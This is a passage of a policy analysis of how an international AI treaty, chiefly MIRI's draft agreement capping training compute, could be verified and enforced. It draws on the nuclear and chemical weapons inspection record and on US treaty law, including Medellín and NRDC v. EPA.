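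Dean Acheson, who had overseen the earlier version, thought Moscow would read the punishment clause as a threat of war. The clause also added little, because whatever the voting rules, other countries would still have had to confront a nuclear-armed violator or back down. Dropping it might not have saved the plan, since Stalin did not want foreign inspectors and already had a bomb project, which tested its first bomb in 1949.

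### How states have behaved under inspection

Inspectors have often detected serious violations. Governments have had more trouble acting on what they found.

Iraq was the worst failure of detection. It belonged to the Non-Proliferation Treaty and admitted inspectors to the sites it declared, but after the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors with much wider powers discovered a large secret programme to enrich uranium. The IAEA responded in 1997 with a model protocol that lets inspectors look for undeclared material. A separate UN commission oversaw the destruction of Iraq's other banned weapons, and when Iraq obstructed it, the United States and Britain bombed the country in 1998. In 2003 the United States invaded to remove weapons stockpiles that did not exist. The inspectors had achieved more than the US government believed, so even successful inspection may not reassure a suspicious government.

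The IAEA caught **North Korea** early, finding in 1992 that the country's plutonium did not match its declaration. The agency used intelligence from member states to demand a special inspection. North Korea refused, and the Board reported it to the Security Council in 1993. After a decade of partial agreements, North Korea left the treaty in 2003, and it tested a bomb in 2006. The Security Council imposed sanctions, but North Korea kept its weapons. In 2024 Russia vetoed the renewal of the expert panel that monitored those sanctions.

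Iran's case shows how long a referral can take. In June 2025 the IAEA Board found Iran in breach by 19 votes to 3, with 11 abstentions (MyJoyOnline). It put off reporting to the Security Council, according to a UK government statement (2025), and Israel began bombing Iran the next day. The Board made the referral on September 9, 2026, almost 15 months after its finding, by 23 votes to 3 with 8 abstentions (Al-Monitor, 2026). Russia and China, which can veto any new sanctions, were two of the three countries opposed. It was the Board's first such referral of Iran in 20 years, and inspectors had lost access to key sites since the Israeli and American attacks, according to *IAEA board refers Iran to UN Security Council* (Gauquelin and Zappei, 2026).

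The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran included one way around the Security Council veto. If a participant complained of a serious breach, earlier UN sanctions would return after 30 days unless the Council voted to keep them lifted. A permanent member could therefore use its veto to restore the sanctions but not to block them. Britain, France and Germany triggered this "snapback" in August 2025, and the sanctions returned a month later, although Russia and China disputed that the move was valid. An AI treaty could likewise set penalties in advance that apply unless members vote to stop them.

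Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013, after a sarin attack near Damascus, and gave up about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals. OPCW investigators later found that the Syrian air force had kept using chemical weapons. In July 2020 the OPCW's Executive Council concluded that Syria had failed to declare and destroy its whole arsenal, as HSToday reports. Twenty-nine countries voted in favour, one more than the minimum. The next year the full conference suspended Syria's voting rights. This was Syria's main penalty from the international system, because Russia and China had already vetoed Security Council sanctions over chemical weapons in 2017.

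The Biological Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1975, bans biological weapons but created no inspectorate. Members could complain about violations only to the Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. The Soviet Union broke the convention by building a secret programme that employed tens of thousands of people. When anthrax leaked from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk in 1979 and killed at least 66 people, officials blamed contaminated meat. President Boris Yeltsin admitted the military's role in 1992.

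These cases leave out the many states that complied. By July 2023 the OPCW had verified the destruction of every chemical weapons stockpile its members had declared, including America's. But those states had decided they no longer wanted the weapons, whereas the leading AI developers and their governments want better models.

### The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft

The most detailed draft of an AI treaty comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a California nonprofit that expects superintelligence built with present methods to cause human extinction. The draft, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (November 2025), would halt progress towards superintelligence, possibly for decades, while letting people keep using existing models.

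The draft sets its limits by the number of computing operations in a training run:

- Below 10²² operations, a developer needs no permission.
- Between 10²² and 10²⁴, the developer must report its code, data and planned computing in advance. American and Chinese inspectors at the site must both approve the run in writing.
- Above 10²⁴, training is illegal. For models that already exist, further training is illegal above 10²³.

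The upper limit is a hundredth of the threshold in the FRONTIER Act. A training run at that limit costs about a million dollars, and training the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 took roughly three times as much computing.

Members would also have to register their chips. Any cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a declared facility within 120 days. Each government would file a register listing the chips' location, type, quantity and, where available, serial numbers, and update it every 90 days. The government would need approval to move any of the chips.

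The figure of 16 follows from the training limits. At realistic efficiency, one H100 performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second, so 16 of them would need about a week to reach 10²² operations and two years to reach 10²⁴.

The most unusual provisions would have members ban or monitor research on better AI chips, on techniques that would undermine monitoring, and on training methods that greatly raise a general model's abilities or reduce the computing it needs. Research on narrow uses such as medical diagnosis would stay legal. Each government would punish violations at home, and international officials could interview researchers and place auditors in high-risk organisations.

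Two bodies would run the system. A Coalition Technical Body would carry out inspections, keep the registers and propose changes to the thresholds. In an urgent case, its Director-General could tighten a threshold immediately, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the Executive Council approved it. At first, the Council's only members would be the United States and China, and each could veto any decision.

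The draft therefore combines treaty duties with later decisions that bind every member. Inspectors could refuse a training run, and the technical body could order a pause. This comes close to giving companies orders, but the legal duty to obey would still fall on the state.

MIRI says its Council emulates the nuclear agency's Board, but the voting rules are very different.

| | IAEA | OPCW | MIRI's draft |
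|---|---|---|---|
| Governing body | 35 countries | 41 countries | The United States and China at first |
| Starting a special or challenge inspection | The agency can request one, and a Board majority can demand it | One member's request, unless 31 countries vote to stop it | Both Council members must agree |
| Finding a breach | Simple majority of those voting | 28 votes | Both Council members must agree |
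| The body's own penalties | Loss of assistance; suspension of rights | Suspension of rights | Closer monitoring; loss of chips |
| Notice to withdraw | Three months, under the Non-Proliferation Treaty | 90 days | 12 months |

If the Council found a breach, it could also call for sanctions or recommend "protective actions", which range from cyber sabotage to military strikes on data centres. As a last resort, any member could take such action on credible evidence, and the Council would review it afterwards.

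### What inspectors could check

Large data centres are hard to hide because they occupy big buildings and use a lot of electricity. MIRI thinks intelligence services could probably locate sites with about 10,000 H100s or the equivalent. It is unsure about sites with 1,000 and expects those with fewer than 100 to be quite difficult to find. MIRI concedes in *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* that its own limit of 16 chips probably cannot be monitored reliably.

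Inspectors at a declared site could check the number of chips against the register and read the code and logs. They could also measure power use, heat and network traffic, which differ between training a model and running one. The most convincing check would be to rerun a sample of the declared work and see whether it gives the same result, because this does not depend on the operator's honesty.

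The IAEA already monitors nuclear sites with more than 1,400 cameras and about 23,000 seals. Comparable equipment for chips is less mature. MIRI cites an estimate that it would take two to five years to develop chips that can report their own use and resist tampering by a capable state. Until then, inspectors would have to be present or confirm that the chips were switched off.

Inspectors would have to look beyond the best-known companies. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks computing power, estimates that OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and the AI laboratories inside Google and Meta together probably use less than half of the world's AI computing.

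Even good inspectors would learn little about research that happens in a few people's heads or on ordinary computers. To detect such research, MIRI proposes relying on interviews and whistleblowers, and offering informants asylum. Inspectors might also overlook what an existing model can do when it gets more computing power to work on a problem, and a limit on training does not restrict that use of computing power. The UK AI Security Institute found that the computing an AI agent needs to complete software and hacking tasks grows with the length of the task.

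### How efficiency gains weaken a compute threshold

MIRI uses an estimate that the computing needed to reach a given level of ability falls threefold each year. At that rate, a training run of 10²⁴ operations could match today's 10²⁶ run in a little over four years. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., December 2025) later estimated a fall of about sixfold a year, which would shorten the time to about two and a half years.

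These gains already affect the thresholds that lawmakers have proposed. Kaplan wrote on December 4 that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations, so the FRONTIER Act would not cover them.

An international body could keep lowering the threshold, but it would then have to watch ever smaller clusters. MIRI wants to restrict research mainly because it expects that ordinary home computers would otherwise eventually become powerful enough to matter, and it does not want anyone to monitor those. If the ban on new methods failed, both the threshold and the chip registers would gradually lose their value.

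### Objections and replies

One reader of MIRI's post objected that the limits are far too strict, since the European Union's threshold for "systemic risk" is 10²⁵ operations and California's for a frontier model is 10²⁶. MIRI replies that nobody knows how much computing would produce superintelligence, and compares this to driving in fog towards a cliff at an unknown distance. Another reader objected that the limits may be too loose, because 10²⁰ operations might be enough to produce it. One H100 could do that many in about 27 hours, and no inspectorate could police that. MIRI's argument for caution is reasonable, but it gives no particular reason to set a limit at 10²⁴.

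Critics of the research ban share Amodei's worry about denying safety researchers better models to study, and add that such models are useful as research assistants. MIRI answers that early systems may not be trustworthy or clever enough to solve the problem, and that relying on them would be "an irresponsible gamble". The draft lets the technical body approve exceptions, including for safety evaluations. How much safety research could continue would depend on how readily officials granted them.

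Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* argues that a related plan for a long slowdown would leave large stocks of chips and unused techniques in place, and that a country that broke the agreement could use them all at once and might have superintelligence within a week. MIRI's research ban would keep unused techniques from piling up, and the Council could cap chip production. But the draft would leave existing chips in place so that people could keep using AI, and MIRI accepts that this gives other countries less time to react.

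The plan could also help an authoritarian government, since it centralises computing and tracks researchers. MIRI replies that the present course is worse, because one to ten people might end up controlling a superintelligence. That supports some restraint on developers, but it does not show that the draft would protect researchers from their own governments. The whistleblower rules would help with this.

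To justify the clause on force, MIRI relies on Article 51 of the UN Charter, which recognises self-defence "if an armed attack occurs". This is a legal problem because a training run is not an armed attack in any ordinary sense, and treaty members cannot sign away the protection that the Charter gives to non-members. MIRI argues that governments would act against such a threat anyway, and that written conditions would make abuse less likely. Abecassis, a co-author of the draft, presents the agreement as a defensive military coalition of former rivals.

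The hardest question is why Washington or Beijing would sign an agreement. MIRI admits that the political will does not exist and that the United States would give up its lead. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) suggests that the two countries begin with a joint pledge not to use AI for purposes such as attacking critical infrastructure. They would then set up secure channels between officials and give notice of large training runs, and only later negotiate limits. The incident channel that Trump and Xi agreed to in September resembles the second step.

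### A suspected training run

Suppose the draft is in force and Japan believes a developer in Brazil is secretly training a model with 5 × 10²⁴ operations, five times the legal limit.

In a hypothetical case, Brazil's latest register lists a data centre with 2,000 H100s that is supposed only to run existing models, and the developer has reported no training. Japan has power readings and a tip from an employee that suggest otherwise. It notifies Brazil, the Director-General and the Council. Brazil must acknowledge the complaint within 36 hours and explain within five days.

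Japan is not satisfied with Brazil's explanation and asks for a challenge inspection. The United States and China both agree to it. Brazil must admit the inspectors within 24 hours, and until then officials can watch the site and search vehicles that leave. The inspectors, whom both Japan and Brazil have approved, find that the developer's records do not match the work done on the chips.

Under a vote-and-sanction system, if the United States and China both found that Brazil had broken the agreement, they would order it to give up the chips and call on members to restrict trade if it refused. Brazil's own police would have to shut the data centre down, because the Council would have no force of its own.

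The process could take little more than a week if the Council acted at once. A training run on 2,000 chips would last about a month, so the inspectors would probably arrive in time. With 20,000 chips, the run would finish in about three days, before Brazil had to explain itself. The body would then need to find and secure a finished model, which is much harder than stopping a training run.

A veto could end the case before any inspection took place. The United States could block an inspection of an American developer, China could block one of a Chinese developer, and either could protect an ally. Under the OPCW's rule, Japan's request would go ahead unless 31 countries objected. Negotiators could adopt that rule for inspections and keep the veto only for penalties. Under the current draft, the United States and China would each rely on their own intelligence services to check the other, and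 the remaining members would have little say.

A claim of secrecy would be less of an obstacle. Brazil might say that the data centre did military work, and the draft allows less intrusive checks at sensitive sites. But the chips would have to be switched off if the technical body could not confirm what they were doing. Brazil could also reject individual inspectors, so the draft has officials prepare lists in advance. An American developer could raise a constitutional objection to the search.

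Withdrawal is the most serious weakness. Brazil would have to give 12 months' notice and, during that time, remove its large clusters and chipmaking equipment or make them unusable. These terms are much tougher than those of the nuclear and chemical treaties. Yet a government willing to defy an inspection would probably ignore the withdrawal terms too, as North Korea ignored its obligations before it left. Other members could then impose sanctions, use force, or cut off Brazil's supply of new chips, though a cutoff would not stop Brazil from using the chips it already had.

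## How the United States could accept such a body's authority

If the United States joined an organisation like the one in MIRI's draft, other governments could hold the country to its promises. But a company in California would not have to obey the organisation until American law required it to, which usually takes a separate act of Congress.

### Four ways to make the commitment

| Route | Who must approve | What it can bind | How a President leaves | Example |
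|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treaty | Two-thirds of the senators voting | The country, and companies if Congress passes a law to carry it out | By giving the notice the treaty requires | Chemical Weapons Convention (1997) |
| Congressional-executive agreement | Both houses and the President | The country, and companies through the same law | Probably by notice, though the law stays in force | North American Free Trade Agreement (1993) |
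| Sole executive agreement | The President | The country, within powers the President already has | By notice, without asking Congress | Paris Agreement on climate change (2015) |
| Non-binding commitment | The President | Nobody | By ceasing to honour it | US-China dialogue on AI (2026) |

A treaty is the hardest option to get approved. The Senate accepted the Chemical Weapons Convention by 74 votes to 26 and attached 28 conditions. An AI treaty would need 67 votes if every senator took part. In September, 17 Democratic senators urged Trump to seek common testing rules with China and consider a mutual pause in development, according to IANS's *US senators seek AI safety pact with China* (2026). Even if every other Democrat joined them, a treaty would need many Republican votes.

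A congressional-executive agreement needs a majority in the House and, in practice, usually 60 votes in the Senate to end debate. The North American Free Trade Agreement (NAFTA) passed the Senate 61 to 38, too few votes for a treaty. Congress approved NAFTA and changed American law to match it in a single act. The Chemical Weapons Convention went through the Senate as a treaty, and Congress then took another 18 months to pass the law that opened American plants to inspectors. Some scholars argue that major agreements must go to the Senate as treaties, and senators have usually insisted on this for arms control. But Congress approved a 1972 agreement limiting American and Soviet missiles by joint resolution. A congressional-executive agreement looks like the most practical route for AI, since Congress would have to legislate anyway.

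A President acting alone can promise only what he already has the power to do, such as sharing CAISI's test results with another government. He therefore cannot promise that Anthropic will stop training. A 1961 law also forbids him to commit the country to militarily significant limits on its armaments without a treaty or an act of Congress, so he might need one or the other to agree to a cap on military AI.

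Non-binding commitments are the quickest option. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) describes one, the "Super Intelligence Dialogue," which needed no vote. The two governments' announcements differed slightly. The White House promised another exchange on "SI" by November, while Beijing promised one on "AI" in November (ChinaTechNews.com, *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI*, 2026). In Shenzhen on November 19, Trump and Xi also agreed to establish "minimum guardrails" for AI, according to *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (BigGo Finance, 2026). Such a phrase may guide officials, but inspectors and judges could not apply it.

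### How a President can leave

The Constitution sets out how to make a treaty but not how to end one. On January 7, 2026, President Trump announced that the United States would leave more than 60 international agreements and organisations, including the UN climate convention, which the Senate had approved unanimously in 1992. *Can a President Unilaterally Withdraw—and Rejoin—the UN Climate Treaty?* (Nevitt and Patel, 2026) concludes that nobody is likely to stop him. When President Carter ended a defense treaty with Taiwan, the Supreme Court dismissed a senator's challenge without deciding whether Carter had the power to do so. In 2002 a federal judge dismissed a similar suit over withdrawal from the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty.

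Most scholars accept that a President may withdraw from a treaty if he follows its terms and Congress has not set limits. Under the climate convention, withdrawal cannot take effect until one year after formal notice, according to Just Security. Harold Koh, a former State Department legal adviser, argues instead that leaving a treaty should require the same kind of approval as joining it, but no court has adopted his rule.

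Congress could try to make an AI agreement harder to leave. In 2019 it required four months' notice before any withdrawal from the Open Skies Treaty, which allowed unarmed surveillance flights. The Justice Department said the requirement interfered with the President's exclusive authority over diplomacy. In 2023 Congress barred the President from withdrawing the United States from NATO without a two-thirds Senate vote or an act of Congress. If a President ignored such a law, the courts might again refuse to hear the case.

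Rejoining a treaty may not require a new Senate vote. Nevitt and Patel think the Senate's 1992 approval of the UN climate convention still stands, so a later President could return to it without asking again. The Competitive Enterprise Institute argues in *Trump withdraws from UN Framework Convention; ends illusion we’ll always have Paris* that the Senate would have to consent again. The United States has joined, left, rejoined and again left the Paris Agreement. A four-year absence could do more harm to a cap on AI training than to a climate target, because a developer could build and publish a dangerous model in that time. China would also have reason to keep chips and research in reserve in case the United States left.

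A President who withdraws from an agreement does not repeal the statute that implements it, so Congress can decide which duties should outlast membership. To get a warrant for a routine chemical inspection, the government must show that the Chemical Weapons Convention is in force for the United States. Withdrawal would therefore end those warrants, but possessing a chemical weapon would remain a federal crime. Congress could likewise write a cap on AI training that survives withdrawal, though developers would object to a limit that no longer bound their foreign rivals.

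Congress can also break an agreement while the United States remains a member. ASIL's *International Agreements and U.S. Law* explains that a later statute overrides an earlier treaty in American courts, but that other countries can still hold the United States responsible for the breach. In 1971 Congress reopened imports of chrome from white-ruled Rhodesia despite a binding UN embargo, and the D.C. Circuit held that Congress had the power to do so.

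### Why joining would not bind a developer

Some treaty provisions are "self-executing", meaning judges can apply them directly. Many are not, and the Congressional Research Service's *International Law and Agreements* notes that Congress must pass implementing legislation before courts can enforce those.

Without implementing legislation, a treaty promise to comply with an international body's decisions may not be enforceable in American courts, as *Medellín v. Texas* (2008) shows. The International Court of Justice had ruled that the United States violated the rights of 51 Mexicans on death row, because police had not told them they could contact their consulate. It required American courts to reconsider the cases. The United States had promised in the UN Charter to comply with the court's decisions, and President George W. Bush told state courts to do so. The Supreme Court held, six to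 three, that the promise called for future action by the political branches and did not bind judges. It also held that a President cannot turn such a promise into domestic law alone. Texas executed José Medellín that August, which put the United States in breach of its treaty obligation.

An AI treaty under which each member "undertakes to comply" would probably have the same weakness. If the international body told the US government to halt a training run at OpenAI, the company could lawfully continue, even if the President ordered it to stop. Negotiators could try to make the duty self-executing, but lawyers generally accept that a treaty cannot by itself create a crime or spend federal money.

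Congress has wide power to pass the missing law. In *Missouri v. Holland* (1920), the Supreme Court upheld a statute protecting birds that migrate between the United States and Canada because it carried out a valid treaty. Lower courts had struck down an earlier bird law, passed without a treaty, as beyond Congress's powers. Congress would seldom need the treaty to regulate frontier developers, because it can already regulate companies that sell across state lines. The treaty would matter more for a hobbyist or a university laboratory that trained a model and sold nothing.

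In *Bond v. United States* (2014), the Supreme Court narrowly read a statute that carried out the chemical-weapons treaty. Carol Anne Bond had spread irritating chemicals on the property of a woman who was having an affair with her husband, and the woman burned her thumb. Prosecutors charged Bond under the statute, which covered almost any toxic chemical. The justices threw out the conviction, and the majority held that Congress must be clear before a court will read a treaty statute to cover a purely local crime. Three justices would have limited what Congress can do to carry out a treaty. An AI statute should therefore define its targets by computing power or tested capability, because a court could throw out a student's conviction under a loose ban on "developing dangerous AI".

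Neither a treaty nor its implementing law can override constitutional rights. A US military court had convicted a civilian, without a jury, of killing her husband, an Air Force sergeant, on a base in England. An agreement with Britain allowed the trial, but the Supreme Court ruled for her in *Reid v. Covert* (1957). Justice Black wrote for four justices that no agreement with a foreign country can free the government from the Constitution's limits. MIRI's proposed ban on some AI research would therefore face the same free-speech objections under a treaty as under an ordinary statute, and international inspectors would need a warrant or some other lawful basis to enter.

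### Whether later decisions can become American law

Congress could write today's training limit into a statute, but an international body would have to keep lowering it. The hardest legal question is whether each new limit could bind American companies automatically.

The closest precedent is the D.C. Circuit's *Natural Resources Defense Council v. Environmental Protection Agency* (2006). Members of the Montreal Protocol had agreed to end production of methyl bromide, a pesticide that damages the ozone layer, except for uses they later approved as critical. For 2005 they allowed the United States 8,942 tonnes for such uses, with at most 7,659 from new production and the rest from stocks. They also agreed that each country should take its stocks into account. The Environmental Protection Agency then permitted the full amount of new production. The Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental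 group, sued because American stocks seemed large enough to cover the entire allowance.

NRDC argued that the members' decisions were law because the Clean Air Act required the agency to act consistently with the protocol. Judge Raymond Randolph disagreed. If the decisions were law, he wrote, Congress had either handed lawmaking to an international body or let that body amend a treaty without the President's signature and the Senate's consent. He imagined a fuel-saving treaty with France and Germany whose members later agreed to cap highway speeds at 45 miles per hour. In his view, nobody would think that agreement had changed American law.

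The ruling is narrower than that example suggests. Randolph read the Clean Air Act to avoid the constitutional question, and left open whether Congress could give such decisions legal force. He also noted that the decisions would not become law "without congressional action". Judge Harry Edwards, who agreed with the result, stressed that the protocol had merely left the members to agree on details later.

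Both sides also accepted that the decisions were not "adjustments", the protocol's formal method for tightening its timetable. Congress had expressly included adjustments in the Clean Air Act's definition of the protocol. If an AI statute did the same for new training limits, a court might have to answer the question Randolph avoided.

Julian Ku, a law professor whose work the court cited, interpreted the ruling as a rejection of delegating power to treaty bodies (*DC Circuit Rejects Delegation to International Environmental Institutions*, Opinio Juris, 2006). The case against automatic effect is partly about accountability, because an agency head answers to the President and can be fired, whereas an international official answers to many governments. The Constitution also requires people who exercise significant authority under federal law to hold office by US appointment. Automatic changes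 would also bypass the Senate.

Defenders can reply that the Senate or Congress would have approved the procedure in advance and could override any result. Courts also tend to allow broader delegations in foreign affairs. Edward Swaine, another scholar the court cited, has argued that international delegations can serve one of the Constitution's aims by keeping power from concentrating in the national government. The American veto on the Council in MIRI's draft would also help, because most limits could not last without the consent of the President's representative. The veto would make the President accountable for the decision, but it would not replace the role of Congress.

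A second post, Opinio Juris' *NRDC v. EPA* (2006), questioned Randolph's view that such decisions are only political commitments. The doubt is justified, because a decision can legally bind the United States towards other countries and still have no force in its courts, as the Supreme Court found in *Medellín* two years later.

Congress could draft around most of the problem in several ways:

- **Fix the limit by date.** When the protocol's members set a 2005 deadline for methyl bromide, Congress told the agency to follow the timetable as it stood on October 21, 1998. This is the safest method, but an AI limit would soon be out of date.
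- **Have an agency adopt each decision.** The Commerce Department could review a new limit, make its own finding and issue it as a rule. The developer would then be obeying an American official, whose reasons a court could review.
- **Let the President trigger a domestic power.** Under a 1945 statute, the President may enforce Security Council sanctions against people in the United States. A UN vote makes the power available, but Americans have to obey only the President's order.

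Having an agency adopt the body's decisions seems best for AI, since this can be quick if Congress allows an interim rule with public comment afterwards. But the agency must be free to refuse, because if it had to adopt every decision, a court could treat its approval as a formality and the original objection would apply again. Other members, however, would doubt that the United States was bound at all if the agency could refuse for any reason. Congress could reduce both problems by setting a deadline of a week or two and listing the permitted grounds for refusal, such as a decision that went beyond the agreement or violated the Constitution.

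### The chemical-weapons statute

The Chemical Weapons Convention Implementation Act of 1998 is the best American model for letting international inspectors into private companies. Congress made the State Department the "National Authority" that deals with the OPCW, and let the President choose which agencies would write the rules. The department must authorise every inspection, and an FBI agent must accompany each team. Congress barred staff of the environmental and workplace-safety agencies from the inspections, so that a visit could not double as an ordinary regulatory inspection.

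The department must try to notify a plant's owner within six hours of learning about a routine inspection. The owner may refuse entry "for any reason or no reason", but the government can then go to a judge without the owner present.

For a routine inspection, the government needs only an administrative warrant. A judge must issue one promptly if officials show, among other things, that the plant is subject to inspection and that the OPCW chose it under the convention's procedures. Officials do not have to suspect a violation. Congress also limited routine inspections of many plants to one a year.

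The Chemical Weapons Convention gives inspectors access for a challenge inspection at a member's request. In the United States, however, officials need a criminal search warrant if the owner refuses. They must show a judge probable cause to believe that someone has broken or is breaking the law, and describe the place and the things they want to search. Showing probable cause would be difficult if another country based its accusation on secret intelligence that it would not share with an American judge.

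Congress protected business secrets too. Unless the convention requires it, inspectors may not examine research, pricing or personnel data, and no sample may leave the country for analysis. If an inspector takes or leaks a company's secrets, the company can seek compensation from the United States. The government must then try to recover the money and impose sanctions of at least ten years on the foreigners responsible. These protections would be valuable to an AI developer because a copy of its model weights could be worth more than everything else in the building.

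Section 102 would be less helpful, because it bars the government from requiring anyone to waive a constitutional right in return for a contract or other benefit. If Congress copied that rule into an AI law, officials might be unable to require developers to consent to inspections as a condition of a licence.

Finally, section 307 lets the President refuse any inspection that he decides may threaten national security, whereas the convention lets a government protect unrelated secrets but not refuse an inspection.

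### The nuclear agreement's security exclusion

The United States negotiated an exception for itself before it accepted the IAEA's stricter inspections. It signed the agreement allowing them, called an Additional Protocol, in June 1998. The Senate consented in March 2004, and Congress passed the implementing act in December 2006. President Bush assigned the work of carrying it out to agencies in February 2008, and the protocol took effect in January 2009, more than ten years after the United States signed it.

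As a recognised nuclear power, the United States did not have to accept inspections. The U.S. Code's *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty—United States Additional Protocol Implementation* describes American participation as "completely voluntary" and meant to encourage other countries. Article 1.b of the protocol lets Washington exclude activities of "direct national security significance" from both inspections and declarations.

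Congress made the exclusion stricter. The U.S. Code's *Foreign Relations and Intercourse* bars American declarations from including any Defense or Energy Department site of direct security significance, and it requires American officials to accompany inspectors at all times. Inspectors may take environmental samples only if the President finds that this would help the IAEA detect secret nuclear work in countries without nuclear weapons, and setting a good example does not count toward that finding.

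The Congressional Record's *Protocol to the Agreement of the International Atomic Energy Agency Regarding Safeguards* (2004) shows that senators expected little inspection. Richard Lugar reported the administration's assurance that an inspection in the United States was very unlikely. Joe Biden called the existing American offer to accept safeguards "more symbolic than real", because until 1994 inspectors had applied them at only four of 250 eligible facilities.

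The Senate's terms are also a precedent for handling later changes to an agreement. The IAEA's Board can amend the protocol's technical annexes, and the Senate asked only that the President notify Congress within 30 days, but it insisted that amendments to the protocol itself take effect in line with the US Constitution. An AI agreement could similarly put its computing thresholds in an annex. However, a threshold that closes a company's main project is more than a technical detail, and senators would probably want a greater say over it.

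### What these exceptions would do to an AI agreement

The nuclear exclusion does little harm to the Non-Proliferation Treaty because everyone already knows the United States has nuclear weapons, and inspectors are there to check other countries. An AI agreement would be different because the most capable developers are American, and China would join largely to check on them.

A broad security exception could exempt the sites that matter most from oversight. The Pentagon has used Claude on classified systems, and officials could claim that almost any leading laboratory does work of direct national security significance. They could also move a training run into a military data centre. China could claim the same exception, and each government would again have to rely on its spies to monitor the other.

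Without an exception, however, a Chinese inspector with access to a developer's code might learn how to copy its best methods, and the Senate would be unlikely to approve an agreement that allowed this. American officials also have a legitimate reason to protect military plans stored on the same computers.

A better exception would protect the secret without excusing the government from proving compliance. The President could keep inspectors out of a room, but would have to offer another check, such as power readings or a rerun of sampled work on equipment both sides trusted. If that failed, the operator would have to switch the chips off, as MIRI's draft requires. The prospect of losing computing time would discourage the government from using the exception to hide a training run. The statute could also require the President to sign each refusal of access, give Congress the reasons in secret,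 and renew the refusal after 30 days.

### From signature to an enforceable order

| Step | Who acts | Whether existing law is enough |
|---|---|---|
| Sign the agreement | President | Yes |
| Approve it | Two-thirds of the Senate, or both houses | Yes for a treaty; the other route needs an act of Congress |
| Set the training limit, penalties and inspection rules | Congress | No, this is the new statute |
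| Register chips and training runs | Commerce Department | Partly, under the Defense Production Act |
| Admit foreign inspectors | State Department, and a judge if the company refuses | Only if the company consents |
| Adopt the body's later decisions | Commerce Department | No |
| Stop a training run inside the country | Commerce Department | No |
| Stop exports of chips or weights | BIS | Largely yes |
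| Punish a company that disobeys | Justice Department and a court | Only for breaches of existing export or production law |

Suppose the United States and China sign an agreement in 2027 that caps training runs at 10²⁶ operations, and Congress approves and implements it in a single act. The act makes the Commerce Department responsible for American developers and gives it ten days to adopt or refuse each new limit.

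Commerce could have used section 705 of the Defense Production Act to start the register before Congress acted, provided Congress had kept that power in force. But the President could give companies' confidential answers to an international body only if he found that withholding them would be contrary to the national defense. Export law could also obstruct inspections, because showing controlled technology to a Chinese inspector in Texas would be a deemed export. BIS could license the visit, but exempting inspections in the act would be simpler.

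Suppose that on June 1, 2029, the body lowers the cap to 10²⁵ operations, effective July 1, while a developer in Texas is halfway through a run of 5 × 10²⁵. The United States now has an international duty to stop the run, but the company does not yet have to do anything. On June 8, the Commerce Department publishes a rule adopting the new cap, with its own written reasons.

The company denies that its run is above the cap and refuses to admit inspectors. Because the site is on the register, the government gets an administrative warrant for a routine inspection. The inspectors compare the computing logs with the power records and confirm the size of the run. On July 2 Commerce orders the company to stop.

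Without the new act, officials would have had no good way to issue that order. BIS could have blocked the export of the finished weights, and the Defense Production Act might have let officials delay the run by filling the data centre with military work. The FRONTIER Act might not help either, because the Secretary would have to find an imminent catastrophic risk, and a run can exceed an international cap without posing one.

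The developer sues in Washington and argues that a foreign body has made American law. The Commerce Department can answer that Congress set the standard and an American official adopted the limit after making a separate finding. The company might also claim compensation for the abandoned training run but would probably lose, because the government stopped the work without taking over the data centre. If the judge upholds the order and the company keeps training, the Justice Department can seek an injunction, and executives who defy it risk being held in contempt.
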